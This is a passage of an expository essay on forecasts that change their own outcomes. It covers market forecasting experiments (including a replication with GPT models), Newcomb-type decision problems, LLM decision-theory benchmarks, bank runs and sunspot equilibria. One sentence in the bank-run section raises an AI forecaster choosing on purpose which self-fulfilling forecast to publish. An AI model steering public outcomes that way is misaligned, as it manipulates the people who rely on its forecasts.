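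When high forecasts lowered the price, it swung widely in the first few rounds and then settled near 60, in most groups well before the tenth round. When high forecasts raised the price, participants soon agreed with one another, but the price moved slowly up and down around 60 and in some groups stayed above 60 for long periods. Most participants' forecasts were within 5% of the price by round 4 when high forecasts raised it, and by round 8 when they lowered it.

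The pay rule helps to explain the difference. If all six participants forecast 75 in a market where high forecasts raise the price, the price is about 74.3, so each is off by 0.7 and earns 99% of the maximum. If all six forecast 75 in a market where high forecasts lower the price, the price is about 45.7 and nobody earns anything, since an error of 7 or more pays nothing. In the first market, almost any shared forecast nearly comes true, so participants have little reason to look for 60.

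They did better by guessing what the rest of their group would forecast, and recent price movements were the best clue. *Can Generative AI agents behave like humans* (del Rio-Chanona, Pangallo and Hommes, 2025) reports that participants in these groups on average added about two-thirds of the latest price change to their forecast, whereas those in the other groups did not follow trends.

In the final version of their study, published in 2009, Heemeijer, Hommes and colleagues treat the quick convergence as support for rational expectations. That support is limited to markets where high forecasts lower the price and the rule stays the same for 50 rounds. Where high forecasts raise the price, everyone errs in the same direction, so Muth's assumption that errors cancel out fails.

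The strength of the reaction may matter as much as its direction. Sonnemans and Tuinstra (2008), in *Positive expectations feedback experiments and number guessing games*, note that players converge quickly in repeated games where each tries to guess a fraction of the group's average guess. As in the Amsterdam markets, high guesses raise the target. But if the fraction is two-thirds and players guess the previous round's target, the error shrinks by a third each round, compared with about 5% in the Amsterdam markets.

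### The experiment with language models

Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues repeated the experiment in the spring of 2024 with language models in place of students. They used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which OpenAI has since replaced. Six copies of a model forecast the price for 50 rounds, with instructions similar to the students'. Each copy always saw the full price history, but the researchers varied how many of its own earlier answers and explanations it could reread and how random its answers were.

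| Forecasters | When high forecasts lower the price | When high forecasts raise the price |
|---|---|---|
| Students | near 60 within about 10 rounds | slow swings, sometimes settling |
| GPT-3.5 | near 60 after about 25 rounds | large, slower swings without settling |
| GPT-4 | near 60 after 10–15 rounds | quickly steady, slightly above 60 |

In these results, the models could reread their last three answers and ran with a high randomness setting. When GPT-4 could reread only its last answer, it did not converge in either kind of market. Like the students, both models followed trends only where high forecasts raised the price. Where high forecasts lowered it, all the copies forecast close to the last price, which makes the price overshoot from one round to the next. The copies also differed from one another less than the students did.

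In one GPT-3.5 market, the price rose for many rounds until one copy of the model lowered its forecast by 2.5 in round 39, although it predicted a further rise in its written explanation. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues attribute the mismatch to the randomness setting, so the turning point may have come from chance rather than reasoning that the price was too high.

*LLM Agents Do Not Replicate Human Market Traders* (2025) reaches the more negative conclusion in its title. Its models managed portfolios as well as forecasting prices up to ten periods ahead. A model that behaves like students when forecasting a single number does not necessarily behave like people who trade.

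### Central banks that forecast themselves

Some central banks, including those of New Zealand, Norway and Sweden, publish forecasts of the interest rates they will set. This is close to what Lucas recommended, but the banks have to allow for the public's reaction to their forecasts.

Suppose a central bank sets its interest rate at twice the inflation rate minus 2 points, and inflation will be 5% minus half the interest rate people expect. If people expect 2%, inflation is 4% and the bank sets 6%. If the bank publishes a forecast of 6% and people believe it, they borrow and spend less, inflation falls to 2%, and the bank sets 2%. The only interest rate forecast that comes true when people believe it is 4%, with inflation at 3%.

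A rate forecast can also be wrong because of unforeseen events. If oil becomes cheaper and inflation is 2% instead of 3%, the bank will set its rate at 2% after forecasting 4%. People who know only the published number may think the bank broke its word. If they know the rule, they can work out the new rate and tell when the bank has departed from the rule. Lucas's argument therefore favours publishing the rule along with the forecast.

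## From 1978: Choosing after seeing the prediction

A contrarian defies a prediction to prove it wrong. Philosophers have also studied people who don't mind being predictable, but whose reward depends on what someone predicted they would do. The best-known case is Newcomb's problem, which the physicist William Newcomb devised and the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969.

In the version in *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017), a player faces a transparent box that contains $1,000 and an opaque box. She can take both boxes or only the opaque one. Before she arrived, a predictor who is right about such choices 99% of the time put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if he expected her to take only that box, and left it empty if he expected her to take both.

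Under causal decision theory, a person compares what each act would cause. The player cannot change what is already in the opaque box. If she thinks it is full with probability p, taking it alone is worth p × $1,000,000 on average, and taking both boxes is worth $1,000 more, so she takes both.

Under evidential decision theory, a person judges each act by the result she should expect given that she does it. If the player takes only the opaque box, it is 99% likely to be full, so she should expect $990,000. If she takes both, she has a 1% chance of $1,001,000 and a 99% chance of $1,000, or $11,000 on average. She therefore takes only the opaque box.

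### Transparent boxes

In 1978 the philosophers Allan Gibbard and William Harper considered a version of Newcomb's problem in which the player can see into both boxes. The contents of the second box show what the predictor expected, so the player learns the prediction before she chooses. Gary Drescher returned to this version in his 2006 book *Good and Real*.

If she sees the million, she can get $1,001,000 by taking both boxes or $1,000,000 by taking one. If she sees an empty box, she can get $1,000 or nothing. A causal theorist takes both boxes in either case. So does an evidential theorist, because she already knows what the box contains and her choice gives her no further evidence about it. A good predictor foresees this and leaves the box empty, so nearly all such players get $1,000.

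Comparing policies helps show whether a player could do better. A policy is a plan that fixes what she does for each thing she might see. She might see a full box or an empty one, with two choices in each case, so there are four policies. How well each one does depends on what the predictor predicts. The predictor described by Yudkowsky and Soares fills the box if the player would take only that box on seeing it full. Wolfgang Schwarz (2018), in *On Functional Decision Theory*, describes one who fills it if he expects that she will in fact take only that box. The table shows what happens if the predictor never makes a mistake.

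| On seeing the million | On seeing an empty box | Result under the "would" rule | Correct predictions under the "will" rule | Result under the "will" rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| one box | one box | $1,000,000 | "one box" | $1,000,000 |
| one box | both | $1,000,000 | "one box" and "both" | $1,000,000 or $1,000 |
| both | one box | $0 | none | impossible |
| both | both | $1,000 | "both" | $1,000 |

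Under the "would" rule, the predictor always has exactly one correct answer, because he predicts what the player would do in a single situation, whether or not she reaches it. Under the "will" rule, his prediction determines what she sees, and what she sees can change what she does. The four policies then match the four ways of responding to a yes-or-no forecast in the bridge example.

The player in the third row behaves like a contrarian. If the predictor expects her to take one box, he fills it, and she takes both. If he expects her to take both, he leaves that box empty, and she takes only that one. Either prediction turns out wrong, so a predictor who never errs cannot play this game with her.

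The player in the second row makes either prediction come true, so the predictor cannot choose between them on accuracy alone. If he predicts "one box" with probability r, she gets r × $1,000,000 + (1 − r) × $1,000 on average, which is less than $1,000,000 unless r is 1. Under the "will" rule, she can be sure of the million only if she would also leave the $1,000 when she sees that the other box is empty, though with a perfect predictor she never has to do so.

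Drescher's own rule was stricter, according to *Timeless Decision Theory*, an earlier blog post by Yudkowsky. The predictor fills the box only if the player would take only that box whether she sees it full or empty, and he errs 1% of the time. A player who would do this averages $990,000, but in one game out of a hundred she sees an empty box, leaves the $1,000 and gets nothing.

### Parfit's hitchhiker

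The philosopher Derek Parfit described a similar problem in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). In Yudkowsky and Soares's version, a woman is dying in the desert. A driver offers to take her to town if she will withdraw $1,000 there and hand it over. The driver cannot enforce the deal but can detect lies with 99% accuracy. Dying would be as bad for the woman as losing $1,000,000.

Once she is safe in town, paying gains her nothing. A causal theorist keeps the money, and so does an evidential theorist, who already knows that she has survived. The driver predicts this and leaves them both in the desert. On average, someone who would pay loses $10,990 (99% of $1,000 plus 1% of $1,000,000), while someone who would refuse loses $990,000.

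Arriving in town corresponds to seeing the million under the "would" rule. The woman has nothing to decide if the driver leaves her behind, so she has only two policies, and the driver always has exactly one correct prediction. Yudkowsky and Soares ask why some philosophers would pay the driver but take both boxes. They suggest that people vividly picture death in the driver story and money in the box story, and that refusing to pay the driver also means betraying someone who saved your life.

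### Functional decision theory

Yudkowsky and Soares hold that a rational person should pay the driver, and should leave the $1,000 even when she can see the million. In their functional decision theory, she asks which output of her decision procedure would have the best results, given that others may have predicted what that procedure does. They compare the player and the predictor to two calculators adding 6,288 and 1,048. If both work properly, anyone who imagines one showing a sum other than 7,336 would imagine the other showing that sum too. So when the player imagines seeing the million and taking both boxes, she should also imagine that the predictor foresaw it.

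With a 99% accurate predictor and the "would" rule, an agent who takes one box on seeing the million gets the million 99% of the time. The other 1% of the time, the agent finds the box empty and takes the $1,000, averaging $990,010 overall. An agent who takes both boxes averages $11,000.

Functional theorists do not treat every correlation this way. Suppose a lesion causes both a love of smoking and a fatal cancer, and smoking is harmless. Refraining would not remove the lesion, and the lesion does not predict anyone's reasoning, so a functional theorist who enjoys smoking smokes. An evidential theorist, at least on the simplest reading, refrains because smoking would be evidence that she has the lesion. Some evidential theorists reply that a person who examines her own desires already has that evidence before she acts. Huttegger, in *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, argues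 that the right kind of deliberation can make this reply work, so that evidential theory agrees with causal theory.

Yudkowsky and Soares think a different example is harder for evidential theorists to answer. A homeowner has heard that her house may have termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. An honest and accurate predictor writes to her that either the house has no termites and she will pay him $1,000 on reading the letter, or it has termites and she will not pay. He sends the letter only when this is correct. An evidential theorist would pay, because paying is good news about the house. But paying does not remove any termites. If 1% of houses have them, a homeowner who would pay loses $10,990 on average, and one who would refuse loses $10,000.

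| Situation | Causal theorist | Evidential theorist | Functional theorist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opaque box | takes both | takes one | takes one |
| Million in view | takes both | takes both | takes one |
| Hitchhiker safe in town | keeps the money | keeps the money | pays |
| Smoking with a possible lesion | smokes | refrains | smokes |
| Termite letter | refuses | pays | refuses |

### Binding oneself in advance

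Suppose that, before the predictor decides, the player can sign a contract that forces her to take only one box if she sees the million. Even a causal theorist would sign, because signing causes the predictor to fill the box. The contract raises her average winnings from $11,000 to $990,010, so it is worth up to $979,010 to her.

An evidential theorist might also pay for a blindfold. If she cannot see the million, she faces the original problem, takes one box and averages $990,000. Yudkowsky and Soares find it alarming that a theory of rationality would lead people to pay to avoid true and relevant information. They argue that if it is rational to bind yourself, it is also rational to act as if you were bound. Some causal theorists, including James Joyce and Simon Burgess, accept that a person may have good reason to commit herself beforehand to an act that she will have good reason not to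 do when the time comes.

In "Assure and Threaten" (1994), the philosopher David Gauthier defended keeping such plans. He argued that a person should carry out a plan as long as she expects to do better by it than if she had never adopted it. The hitchhiker in town should therefore pay, because paying leaves her $1,000 poorer and without the plan she would be dead. The player who sees the million should also keep to her plan, because without it she would probably have found only $1,000.

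But Gauthier's test does not support every plan that pays on average. Under Drescher's rule, a player who sees an empty box gets nothing if she keeps to her plan and would have had $1,000 without the plan, so the test allows her to give it up. A predictor who knows she follows the test will therefore leave the box empty.

### The objections

Schwarz finds the functional theory's advice "insane". Suppose a blackmailer threatens to ruin you unless you pay $1 once, and you will never be in such a situation again. A functional theorist refuses, because people who would refuse rarely receive such threats. Schwarz answers that you have already received the threat and can no longer avoid it. He concedes that neither side can prove its view from premises the other accepts.

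Schwarz also doubts that functional theorists do better. Among players who see the million, those who take both boxes are $1,000 richer. Functional theorists do better only if the comparison includes each player's chance of seeing the million. He thinks this is a reasonable way to compare designs for an agent, but then the answer depends on the agent's world, where someone might reward causal theorists and punish functional ones. He adds that people can gain the same advantage by having different desires. A hitchhiker who would hate breaking a promise more than losing $1,000 pays the driver under causal decision theory too, and the driver can see that she will.

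William MacAskill (2019), in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, proposed a more extreme case. The last person in the universe must take one of two open boxes. The left box contains a bomb that will burn her to death. The right box is empty and costs $100 to take. A long-dead predictor, who erred once in a trillion trillion cases, simulated her and put the bomb in the left box only because the simulation took the right one. The predictor left a note explaining all this. A functional decision theorist takes the left box and burns to death, because someone whose decision procedure is to take the left box will almost never find a bomb there. MacAskill holds that people who are certain of the outcome of each act should choose the act with the best outcome, and that any decision theory should respect this principle.

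In reply, the researcher Abram Demski argued that policies should be judged by the odds before the boxes are opened. Always taking the right box costs $100 almost every time, while always taking the left box loses nothing except in one case in a trillion trillion, when the person dies. Taking the left box therefore has the better average unless death is worse than losing a hundred trillion trillion dollars. Demski compares the person facing the bomb to a gambler who complains about a good bet after losing it, but MacAskill's point is that she is no longer placing the bet.

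Another reader asked what the simulated woman saw. If she saw a left box without a bomb, she would have taken it, as anyone would, so the prediction that she would take the right box was the rare mistake. A functional theorist who sees the bomb can then take the right box. If the simulated woman saw a bomb, a woman who sees one cannot be sure she is not the simulation. As with the transparent boxes, the advice depends on the situation the predictor imagined her in.

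MacAskill also objects that a predictor need not model anyone's reasoning. The predictor might know only that Scots tend to take one box and English people tend to take both. The correlation would then resemble the one in the smoking lesion problem, and a functional theorist would take both boxes, even though the main reason for the theory was the appeal of taking one. Demski replied that taking both may be right against such a weak predictor. Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that they have no general account of what would follow if a fixed procedure gave an output other than its actual one. Schwarz points out that in ordinary mathematics anything follows from a false statement.

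MacAskill prefers to judge acts and characters separately. Keeping the money may be the best act in town, even though the best sort of person to be in the desert is one who will pay. The dispute continues, and *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong* (2026) describes a government that tortures everyone who accepts the theory. A reader replied that someone could invent such a world against any theory. A predictor only has to know which theory the player follows, whether or not that theory is right.

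### Death in Damascus

Gibbard and Harper's 1978 paper also contains a problem in which learning about a prediction seems to make every choice wrong. Soares and Levinstein (2017) give a version with numbers in *Cheating Death in Damascus*. Death tells a traveller in Damascus that he will come for her tomorrow. She can stay or pay $1 to flee to Aleppo, and she values her life at $1,000. Death predicts her perfectly. He wrote down yesterday which city he will go to, and he cannot change the appointment.

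If she is 90% sure that she will stay, she is also 90% sure that Death will be in Damascus. By the causal theory, staying is then worth 10% of $1,000, or $100, and fleeing is worth 90% of $1,000, or $900, minus the $1 fare, which leaves $899. She therefore leans towards Aleppo. But the more she expects to flee, the more she expects Death to be in Aleppo, and the better Damascus looks.

Joyce argues that she should keep revising her expectations until the two cities look equally good. If s is the chance that she stays, this happens when 1,000(1 − s) = 1,000s − 1, so s is 50.05%. Each choice then seems worth $499.50, as if she had about an even chance of living. In fact she always dies, because Death has foreseen her final choice. Evidential and functional decision theorists stay in Damascus, because they expect to die in either city and staying saves the fare.

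In 2014 the philosopher Arif Ahmed added to the problem a fair coin whose result even Death cannot predict. A traveller who chooses her city by tossing the coin has a real one-half chance of surviving, which is worth $499.50 after the average fare. But a causal theorist who has followed Joyce's method already values her own choice at $499.50, so she will not pay a cent for the coin. Soares and Levinstein take this as evidence that the causal theory leaves out a dependence that matters. A random choice likewise helped Holmes only because Moriarty could not predict its result.

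Death can be infallible here because he tells the traveller only that they will meet, which comes true whichever city she chooses. If he named the city, she would go to the other one and he would be wrong.

### Predictions that refer to themselves

Maitzen and Wilson (2003), in *Newcomb's Hidden Regress*, argue that nobody can solve Newcomb's problem because nobody can understand it. The player must believe that the predictor has predicted how many boxes she will take in her present circumstances, and those circumstances include this very belief. She must therefore believe that he has predicted what she will do when she believes that he has predicted what she will do when she believes this, and so on forever. If the regress stops at any level, the player at that level has no reason to leave the $1,000 behind, so taking both boxes is trivially correct and the puzzle disappears.

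Maitzen and Wilson reject the short answer that the predictor has predicted what the player will do in "those circumstances", because it leaves the circumstances unspecified. But a description can refer to itself without being endless. An experimenter could give the player a sheet of paper stating the rules and adding that the predictor has forecast what she will do after reading it. The sheet would be finite, and the predictor could study how people behave after reading it. Yudkowsky and Soares make a similar point about their own theory, citing the logician Stephen Kleene's 1938 result showing how a program can contain an accurate description of itself. Maitzen and Wilson accept that their argument also makes the ordinary one-round prisoner's dilemma, in which each of two players gains by betraying the other, impossible to understand.

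*Timeless Decision Theory* describes a regress that is harder to dismiss. Each of two players wants to cooperate only if the other would cooperate if she does and defect if she doesn't. Each player's choice then depends on how the other's choice depends on hers. Yudkowsky could resolve the regress when the players are exactly alike, since each can expect the other to reach the same conclusion, but he had no general solution.

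Gaifman (1999) argues in *Self-reference and the acyclicity of rational choice* that some information about a choice is meaningless to the person making it. In his example, Adam can take one box containing $10 or two boxes containing $20 in all. A trustworthy Mr. Z. promises him another $100 if he acts irrationally. If Adam takes either option to earn the bonus, he is acting rationally and does not get it. Gaifman concludes that Adam should ignore the offer and take the $20.

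Mr. Z. can still apply his condition afterwards, and Adam gets the bonus if he takes one box on a whim. An observer can make sense of the condition, but Adam can't use it while he is deciding. Gaifman's principle of acyclicity excludes reasoning in which a person's choice rests on a premise about that same choice, and it limits how far people can predict their own choices as they make them. It would seem to rule out Joyce's solution for the traveller, whose forecasts of her own choice guide that choice.

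Gaifman's other example concerns Cassandra, the prophet whom nobody believed. She warns a man against an action and also predicts that he will ignore the warning. Suppose he trusts anyone who has been right at least 90% of the time, and she has been right 18 times out of 20. If he heeds her, her prediction that he would ignore her fails and her record drops to 18 out of 21, or 86%, so he should not have trusted her. If he ignores her, her record rises to 19 out of 21, or 90.5%, so he should have trusted her. Cassandra could avoid this problem by keeping the second prediction to herself.

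### How language models answer

Caspar Oesterheld and colleagues found in December 2024 that large language models were more likely to take one box if they scored higher on decision theory questions and general tests of ability, according to *Every major LLM is a 1 box smoking thirder*, a post that tested models from early 2026.

DTBench is a set of handwritten multiple-choice questions about problems like Newcomb's. Some have correct answers, such as those about what a given theory recommends, and others only show a model's leanings. Epoch AI, a research organisation, reports scores on only the 407 questions with correct answers. Random guessing would get 40% of them right. A second expert checked every answer, so a model that fully understood the subject should score close to 100%.

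*Every Major LLM Endorses Newcomb One-Boxing* (2025) found that every model it tested took one box. It warned that the reasons a model gives may not be its real ones and that different wording might change the answers. In pilot runs, models cooperated with an identical twin in a prisoner's dilemma less often than they took one box, although the two problems have the same structure. A model that reasoned from a single theory should treat them alike, so the models may partly be repeating familiar answers to Newcomb's problem.

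The early-2026 post added the smoking lesion problem. The models took one box and smoked, as functional decision theorists recommend. This is weak evidence that they follow that theory, since many people who have never heard of it would give the same answers.

*Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) uses questions of this kind to measure how similar two models are, by the share of questions they answer the same way. Two models answering at random would agree about 34% of the time. In one sample question, Alice is about to face the transparent boxes and has to decide whether to buy and wear a sleep mask. The mask could be worth hundreds of thousands of dollars to her if she would take both boxes on seeing the million but only one with her eyes covered, and the predictor knows she will wear it.

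## From 1981: Several forecasts that would each come true

For the bridge, the wheat market and both of Simon's elections, exactly one figure would come true if published. When people want to do what they expect others to do, two or more forecasts can each come true. Even a forecaster who knows everything about them may then be unable to predict what they will do, because each of several outcomes will happen if they expect it.

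Bank runs are the standard example. Merton told the story of one in 1948. Diamond and Dybvig (1983), in *Bank Runs, Deposit Insurance, and Liquidity*, built a model that also explains why sensible people put their money in a bank that a rumour can ruin. Diamond (2007), in *Banks and Liquidity Creation*, argues that banks are vulnerable because they let depositors withdraw at any time but make loans that they cannot sell quickly at a high price.

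### A sound bank with two futures

Suppose 100 people each deposit 1 unit in a bank. The bank invests the money in projects that return 1.5 for each unit after two years. If it ends a project after one year, it gets back only the unit it put in. After one year, 25 depositors will need their money, while the other 75 can wait. Nobody knows beforehand which group they will be in, and the bank cannot tell the groups apart later. The bank promises 1.25 to anyone who withdraws after one year, pays people in the order they queue, and divides whatever remains among the others after the second year.

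If only the 25 withdraw, the bank pays out 31.25 and keeps 68.75 invested, which grows to 103.125. Each of the 75 who waited gets 1.375. This is more than 1.25, so they are right to wait, and a forecast of 25 withdrawals comes true.

If all 100 try to withdraw, the bank ends every project, raises 100 units and pays 1.25 each to the first 80 people in the queue. The last 20 get nothing. Anyone who stayed at home would also get nothing, so joining the queue for an 80% chance of 1.25 is better. A forecast of 100 withdrawals therefore comes true as well, although the bank's projects are just as good as before.

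| Others who withdraw after one year | Payment for withdrawing | Payment for waiting |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 1.25 | 1.375 |
| 30 | 1.25 | 1.34 |
| 40 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| 50 | 1.25 | 1.125 |
| 70 | 1.25 | 0.625 |
| 99 | 1.25 with an 80% chance | nothing |

Depositors who can wait do so if they expect fewer than 40 withdrawals, and run if they expect more. The reaction function is therefore 25 for every forecast below 40 and 100 for every forecast above it. Like the contrarian driver's, it jumps, but the jump is upward and leaves a correct forecast on each side, at 25 and 100. A forecast of exactly 40 could also come true, but only if 15 of the 75 patient depositors withdrew while indifferent between withdrawing and waiting. One more withdrawal would give the others a reason to run. Diamond and Dybvig exclude such equilibria as economically meaningless.

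The bank could prevent runs by paying only 1 after the first year, since waiting would then pay 1.5 whatever the others did. But people could get the same 1 or 1.5 by investing on their own. The bank's 1.25 and 1.375 are slightly lower on average, but a sufficiently cautious person prefers them because needing the money early reduces the payout by much less. The bank provides this insurance by promising more than it could pay if everyone withdrew at once.

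### Before and after people deposit

If people knew in advance that a run was certain, they would not deposit, because in a run they would get 1 unit on average and might get nothing, while investing alone guarantees at least 1. A forecast that a run is certain, if believed, therefore prevents the run when people hear it before they deposit and causes it when they hear it afterwards.

Diamond and Dybvig argue that people will still deposit if they think a run is unlikely enough. Almost anything that all depositors notice could then start a run. Their examples include a bad earnings report, a run on another bank and a "negative government forecast", none of which has to reveal anything about the depositors' own bank.

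The economist Irving Fisher had instead argued in 1911 that depositors run because the bank's investments have lost value and no longer cover its deposits, and each tries to limit their own loss. A forecaster could predict such a run from the bank's books. The model shows that a run can happen without such a cause, but it cannot show how many real runs lacked one.

A bank can also announce a rule that leaves only one correct forecast. If it promises to stop paying after 30 withdrawals, it will have paid out 37.5 by that point, and the remaining 62.5 will grow to 93.75, or 1.34 for each of the other 70 people. Waiting therefore pays more than 1.25 however many people join the queue, so only the 25 who need money withdraw, and the bank never has to stop paying.

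This works less well if the number who need money varies. In a year when 35 people need it, the bank turns five of them away. Diamond and Dybvig prove that no contract the bank can offer on its own shares the risk perfectly in such cases, but that government deposit insurance can. If all 100 depositors withdrew, the government would raise 25 units in tax to top up the bank's 100. Because it can raise this tax, depositors who can wait have no reason to run. When the number who need money is known, the government never collects the tax. The bank in their model cannot choose riskier projects, but they acknowledge that insurance could influence a manager who had that choice, and that regulation would probably have to accompany it.

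### What the forecaster can know

Grunberg and Modigliani had concluded in 1954 that private predictions are the difficult part, and that publishing one adds no obstacle in principle. For the bank, a public prediction can be easier to make than a private one. Suppose a forecaster knows the bank's accounts and every depositor's aims, and knows that they all reason perfectly. The forecaster can work out that either 25 or 100 people will withdraw. Predicting privately which it will be also requires knowing what the depositors expect each other to do. But if the depositors trust the forecaster, a published forecast of either number will be correct, and the forecaster can make it without knowing their expectations.

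The forecaster's announcement therefore determines the outcome. Either figure would prove accurate if announced, so accuracy gives no reason to choose one over the other. Whether a forecaster might use this power on purpose has become a pressing question for AI systems.

The announcement has to convince enough people. If the forecaster publishes a forecast of 25 withdrawals but 20 of the patient depositors don't believe it, 45 people withdraw. The 55 who trusted the forecast get 1.19 each, less than the 1.25 they would have received by withdrawing.

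More reasoning does not help the depositors either. Holmes changes stations if he thinks one step further, but a depositor who expects the others to wait decides to wait too, and thinking about what they expect of her does not change her mind. If she starts by expecting a run, she concludes at every step that she should run.

### Sunspots

In the 1870s the English economist William Stanley Jevons tried to link the business cycle to the sunspot cycle. According to Shell's *Sunspot Equilibrium* (2007), economists borrowed the word "sunspot" as a joke. They use it to mean any random public signal that doesn't affect people's tastes, their resources or what they can produce.

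Suppose the depositors all believe that a red sky on the morning when withdrawals open means a run. On a red morning, each expects the other 99 to be in the queue and joins them. On any other morning, each expects only 25 there and waits if she can. Everyone's expectations are correct on both kinds of morning. A depositor who stays home on a red morning because she knows the sky has nothing to do with banking loses her money. If one morning in 50 is red, the chance of a run is 2%. Someone who had studied the bank and its depositors for years without hearing of this belief could not work out that number.

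When people's actions depend on the signal and their expectations are right, the outcome is called a sunspot equilibrium. Shell gave an early example in 1977, in which a signal moved the general price level. In *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies* (1981), Costas Azariadis extended the idea to an economy in which people decide how much to work, and showed that a signal could keep it fluctuating indefinitely. People can also base their expectations on the calendar instead of a random signal. Later work by Azariadis and Roger Guesnerie found that economies that allow sunspot equilibria also tend to allow regular cycles, in which prices alternate between high and low because people expect them to.

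Sunspot equilibria are consistent with rational expectations. Muth's hypothesis requires people's expectations to be right on average, and in a sunspot equilibrium they are. Shell notes that random outcomes in an otherwise predictable setting surprised game theorists, who were used to mixed strategies, much less than they surprised macroeconomists.

### When an irrelevant signal can matter

Cass and Shell (1983), in *Do Sunspots Matter?*, showed that sunspots cannot affect anyone if people all dislike risk, agree on the odds of sunspots, and can trade beforehand in promises that depend on them.

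The proof uses averages. Ann and Ben each have 10 sacks of grain, whatever the colour of the sky, and agree that half of all mornings are red. Suppose trading left Ann with 12 sacks on red mornings and 8 on others, and Ben with the reverse. There are always 20 sacks in all, so each could instead have their average of 10 every morning. Both dislike risk, so both would prefer this. But competitive trading in a complete set of such promises never leaves available a change that would benefit everyone, so the supposed outcome cannot be an equilibrium. The colour of the sky therefore does not affect how much grain each ends up with.

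The result fails if people disagree about the odds. If Ann thinks that 60% of mornings are red and Ben thinks 40%, both will accept a small bet at even odds, and how much each eats then depends on whether the morning is red.

Cass and Shell were more interested in people who agree about the odds but cannot all trade before the signal appears. Nobody can insure against an event that happened before they were born. Cass and Shell therefore considered an older generation, which can trade promises before the signal, and a younger one, which arrives afterwards and can trade only goods.

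When nobody can trade in advance, sunspots can matter only if the economy has at least two equilibria without them. Suppose a market clears at a price of 1 and also at 2. People can then expect 1 after a red morning sky and 2 after any other, and they will be right. If the market clears only at 1, the price has to be 1 whatever the sky looks like. When some people can trade in advance and others cannot, sunspots can matter even if the economy has only one equilibrium without them. There is always also an equilibrium in which everyone ignores sunspots, so the theory shows that they can matter but doesn't imply that they will.

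Shell lists other conditions that can let sunspots in:

- no market exists for some kinds of insurance;
- the economy has no final date;
- some goods come only in whole units;
- some traders are large enough to influence prices.

In the simple economy of *Correlated Equilibria and Sunspots* (1987), random events that don't change economic fundamentals affect the outcome if and only if people observe them differently.

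Sunspots are not necessarily important in practice, even though real economies meet several of these conditions. If an irrelevant signal regularly moved prices, someone could profit by selling insurance against it, and enough insurance would remove the swings. People not yet born cannot buy this insurance, but nearly everyone affected by next month's prices is alive today.

According to Shell, Roger Farmer and Jang-Ting Guo showed in 1994 that a standard model of the business cycle, altered to allow for sunspots, can match the main statistics of business cycles with no other source of randomness. The result is weaker evidence than it sounds, because economists had developed the standard model to explain the same statistics without sunspots.

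### Learning to believe in a signal

A sunspot equilibrium requires everyone to connect the same signal with the same outcome. According to Shell, the economist Michael Woodford showed in 1990 that people in an economy can learn to believe in sunspots under plausible assumptions. Shell adds that results of this kind hold only for specific models.

Here is how such a belief might arise at the bank. Suppose the bank reopens after every run, and depositors expect as many withdrawals as the average on past mornings of the same colour. On the first three red mornings, 25, 25 and 100 people withdrew, the 100 because of an unrelated scare. The average is 50, which is above 40, so on the next red morning everyone runs. The average rises to 62.5, and from then on a red sky reliably predicts a run.

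In this example, people learn to believe in the signal only if they already suspect that it might matter. Depositors who did not sort mornings by colour, and had seen one run in 150 mornings, would expect 25.5 withdrawals and wait.

Laboratory evidence also suggests that a signal needs a shared meaning. Duffy and Fisher (2005), in *Sunspots in the Laboratory*, describe their experiment as the first direct evidence of sunspot equilibria. They compared a closed-book call market, where traders submit bids and offers without seeing anyone else's and all trade takes place at one price, with a double auction, where traders see bids and offers as they come in. The irrelevant signal always influenced the call market but only occasionally the double auction.

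Duffy and Fisher also found that participants had to understand the signal in the same way. An announcement of "high" or "low" suggests which price to expect, but "sunshine" or "rain" does so only if the traders have already agreed on what it means. The difference between the two markets may have a similar explanation. Traders who can't see bids have only the signal to go by, whereas those in a double auction can watch others' offers and ignore the signal if the offers contradict it. This would make sunspots less likely wherever people can observe each other before they commit. A bank queue fits this poorly, because the first people to join must decide before anyone can observe them.

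### When people's information differs slightly

Two different forecasts about the bank can each come true partly because all the depositors know the same facts and know that the others know them. In 1998 the economists Stephen Morris and Hyun Song Shin removed this assumption. *Sentiments and Aggregate Demand Fluctuations*, a paper about economic mood swings, summarizes their result as showing that several equilibria can shrink to one in some games if each person has private information about the underlying conditions.

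Diamond and Dybvig point out that a firm that depends on short-term loans is open to runs just as a bank is. Suppose each of 100 lenders can take back 1 unit now or renew the loan, which pays 1.5 if the firm survives and nothing if it fails. Renewing is worthwhile if the chance of survival is above two-thirds. The firm survives if it can repay everyone who asks. If all the lenders know that it can repay exactly 50 of them, either of two forecasts can be correct: everyone renews and the firm survives, or everyone asks for repayment and it fails.

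Now suppose each lender has only a private estimate of how many lenders the firm can repay, which may be off by up to 1 either way, and nobody has any other information. A lender whose estimate is 40 cannot tell how it ranks among the others'. Anywhere from none to all of them may have lower estimates, and she has no reason to think any number likelier than another. If she assumes that everyone with a lower estimate will ask for their money, she sees only about a 40% chance that 40 or fewer will ask and the firm will survive. She therefore asks for her money too.

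This reasoning starts from the extreme cases. Some firms are so deep in other debts that they will fail even if every lender renews. A lender whose estimate clearly shows such a firm asks for its money back whatever the others do. Lenders with slightly higher estimates know this and do the same. This continues at higher estimates up to about 67, where the chance of survival reaches two-thirds.

At the other extreme, a lender who thinks the firm can repay well over 100 lenders renews whatever the others do. Lenders with slightly lower estimates know this and renew too, and the same reasoning extends down to estimates of about 67. The two chains of reasoning meet there, so a firm that can repay 50 lenders fails and one that can repay 80 survives.

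A forecaster who knows the firm's strength can now predict the outcome without knowing the lenders' mood. Unlike Morgenstern's endless chain of mutual prediction, these two chains end, which makes the outcome predictable. But the lenders have to follow a long line of reasoning and trust each other to follow it too.

The result also depends on the information staying private. If a newspaper prints the exact number that the firm can repay, and everyone believes it, the private estimates no longer matter. All the lenders know the same fact again, so both outcomes are possible, and the lenders are harder to predict than they were before the correct number was published.

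### Giving the public forecast too much weight

*Sentiments and Aggregate Demand Fluctuations* cites a 2002 paper by Morris and Shin for the finding that people who want to coordinate can overreact to public information, which magnifies the effect of any errors in it.

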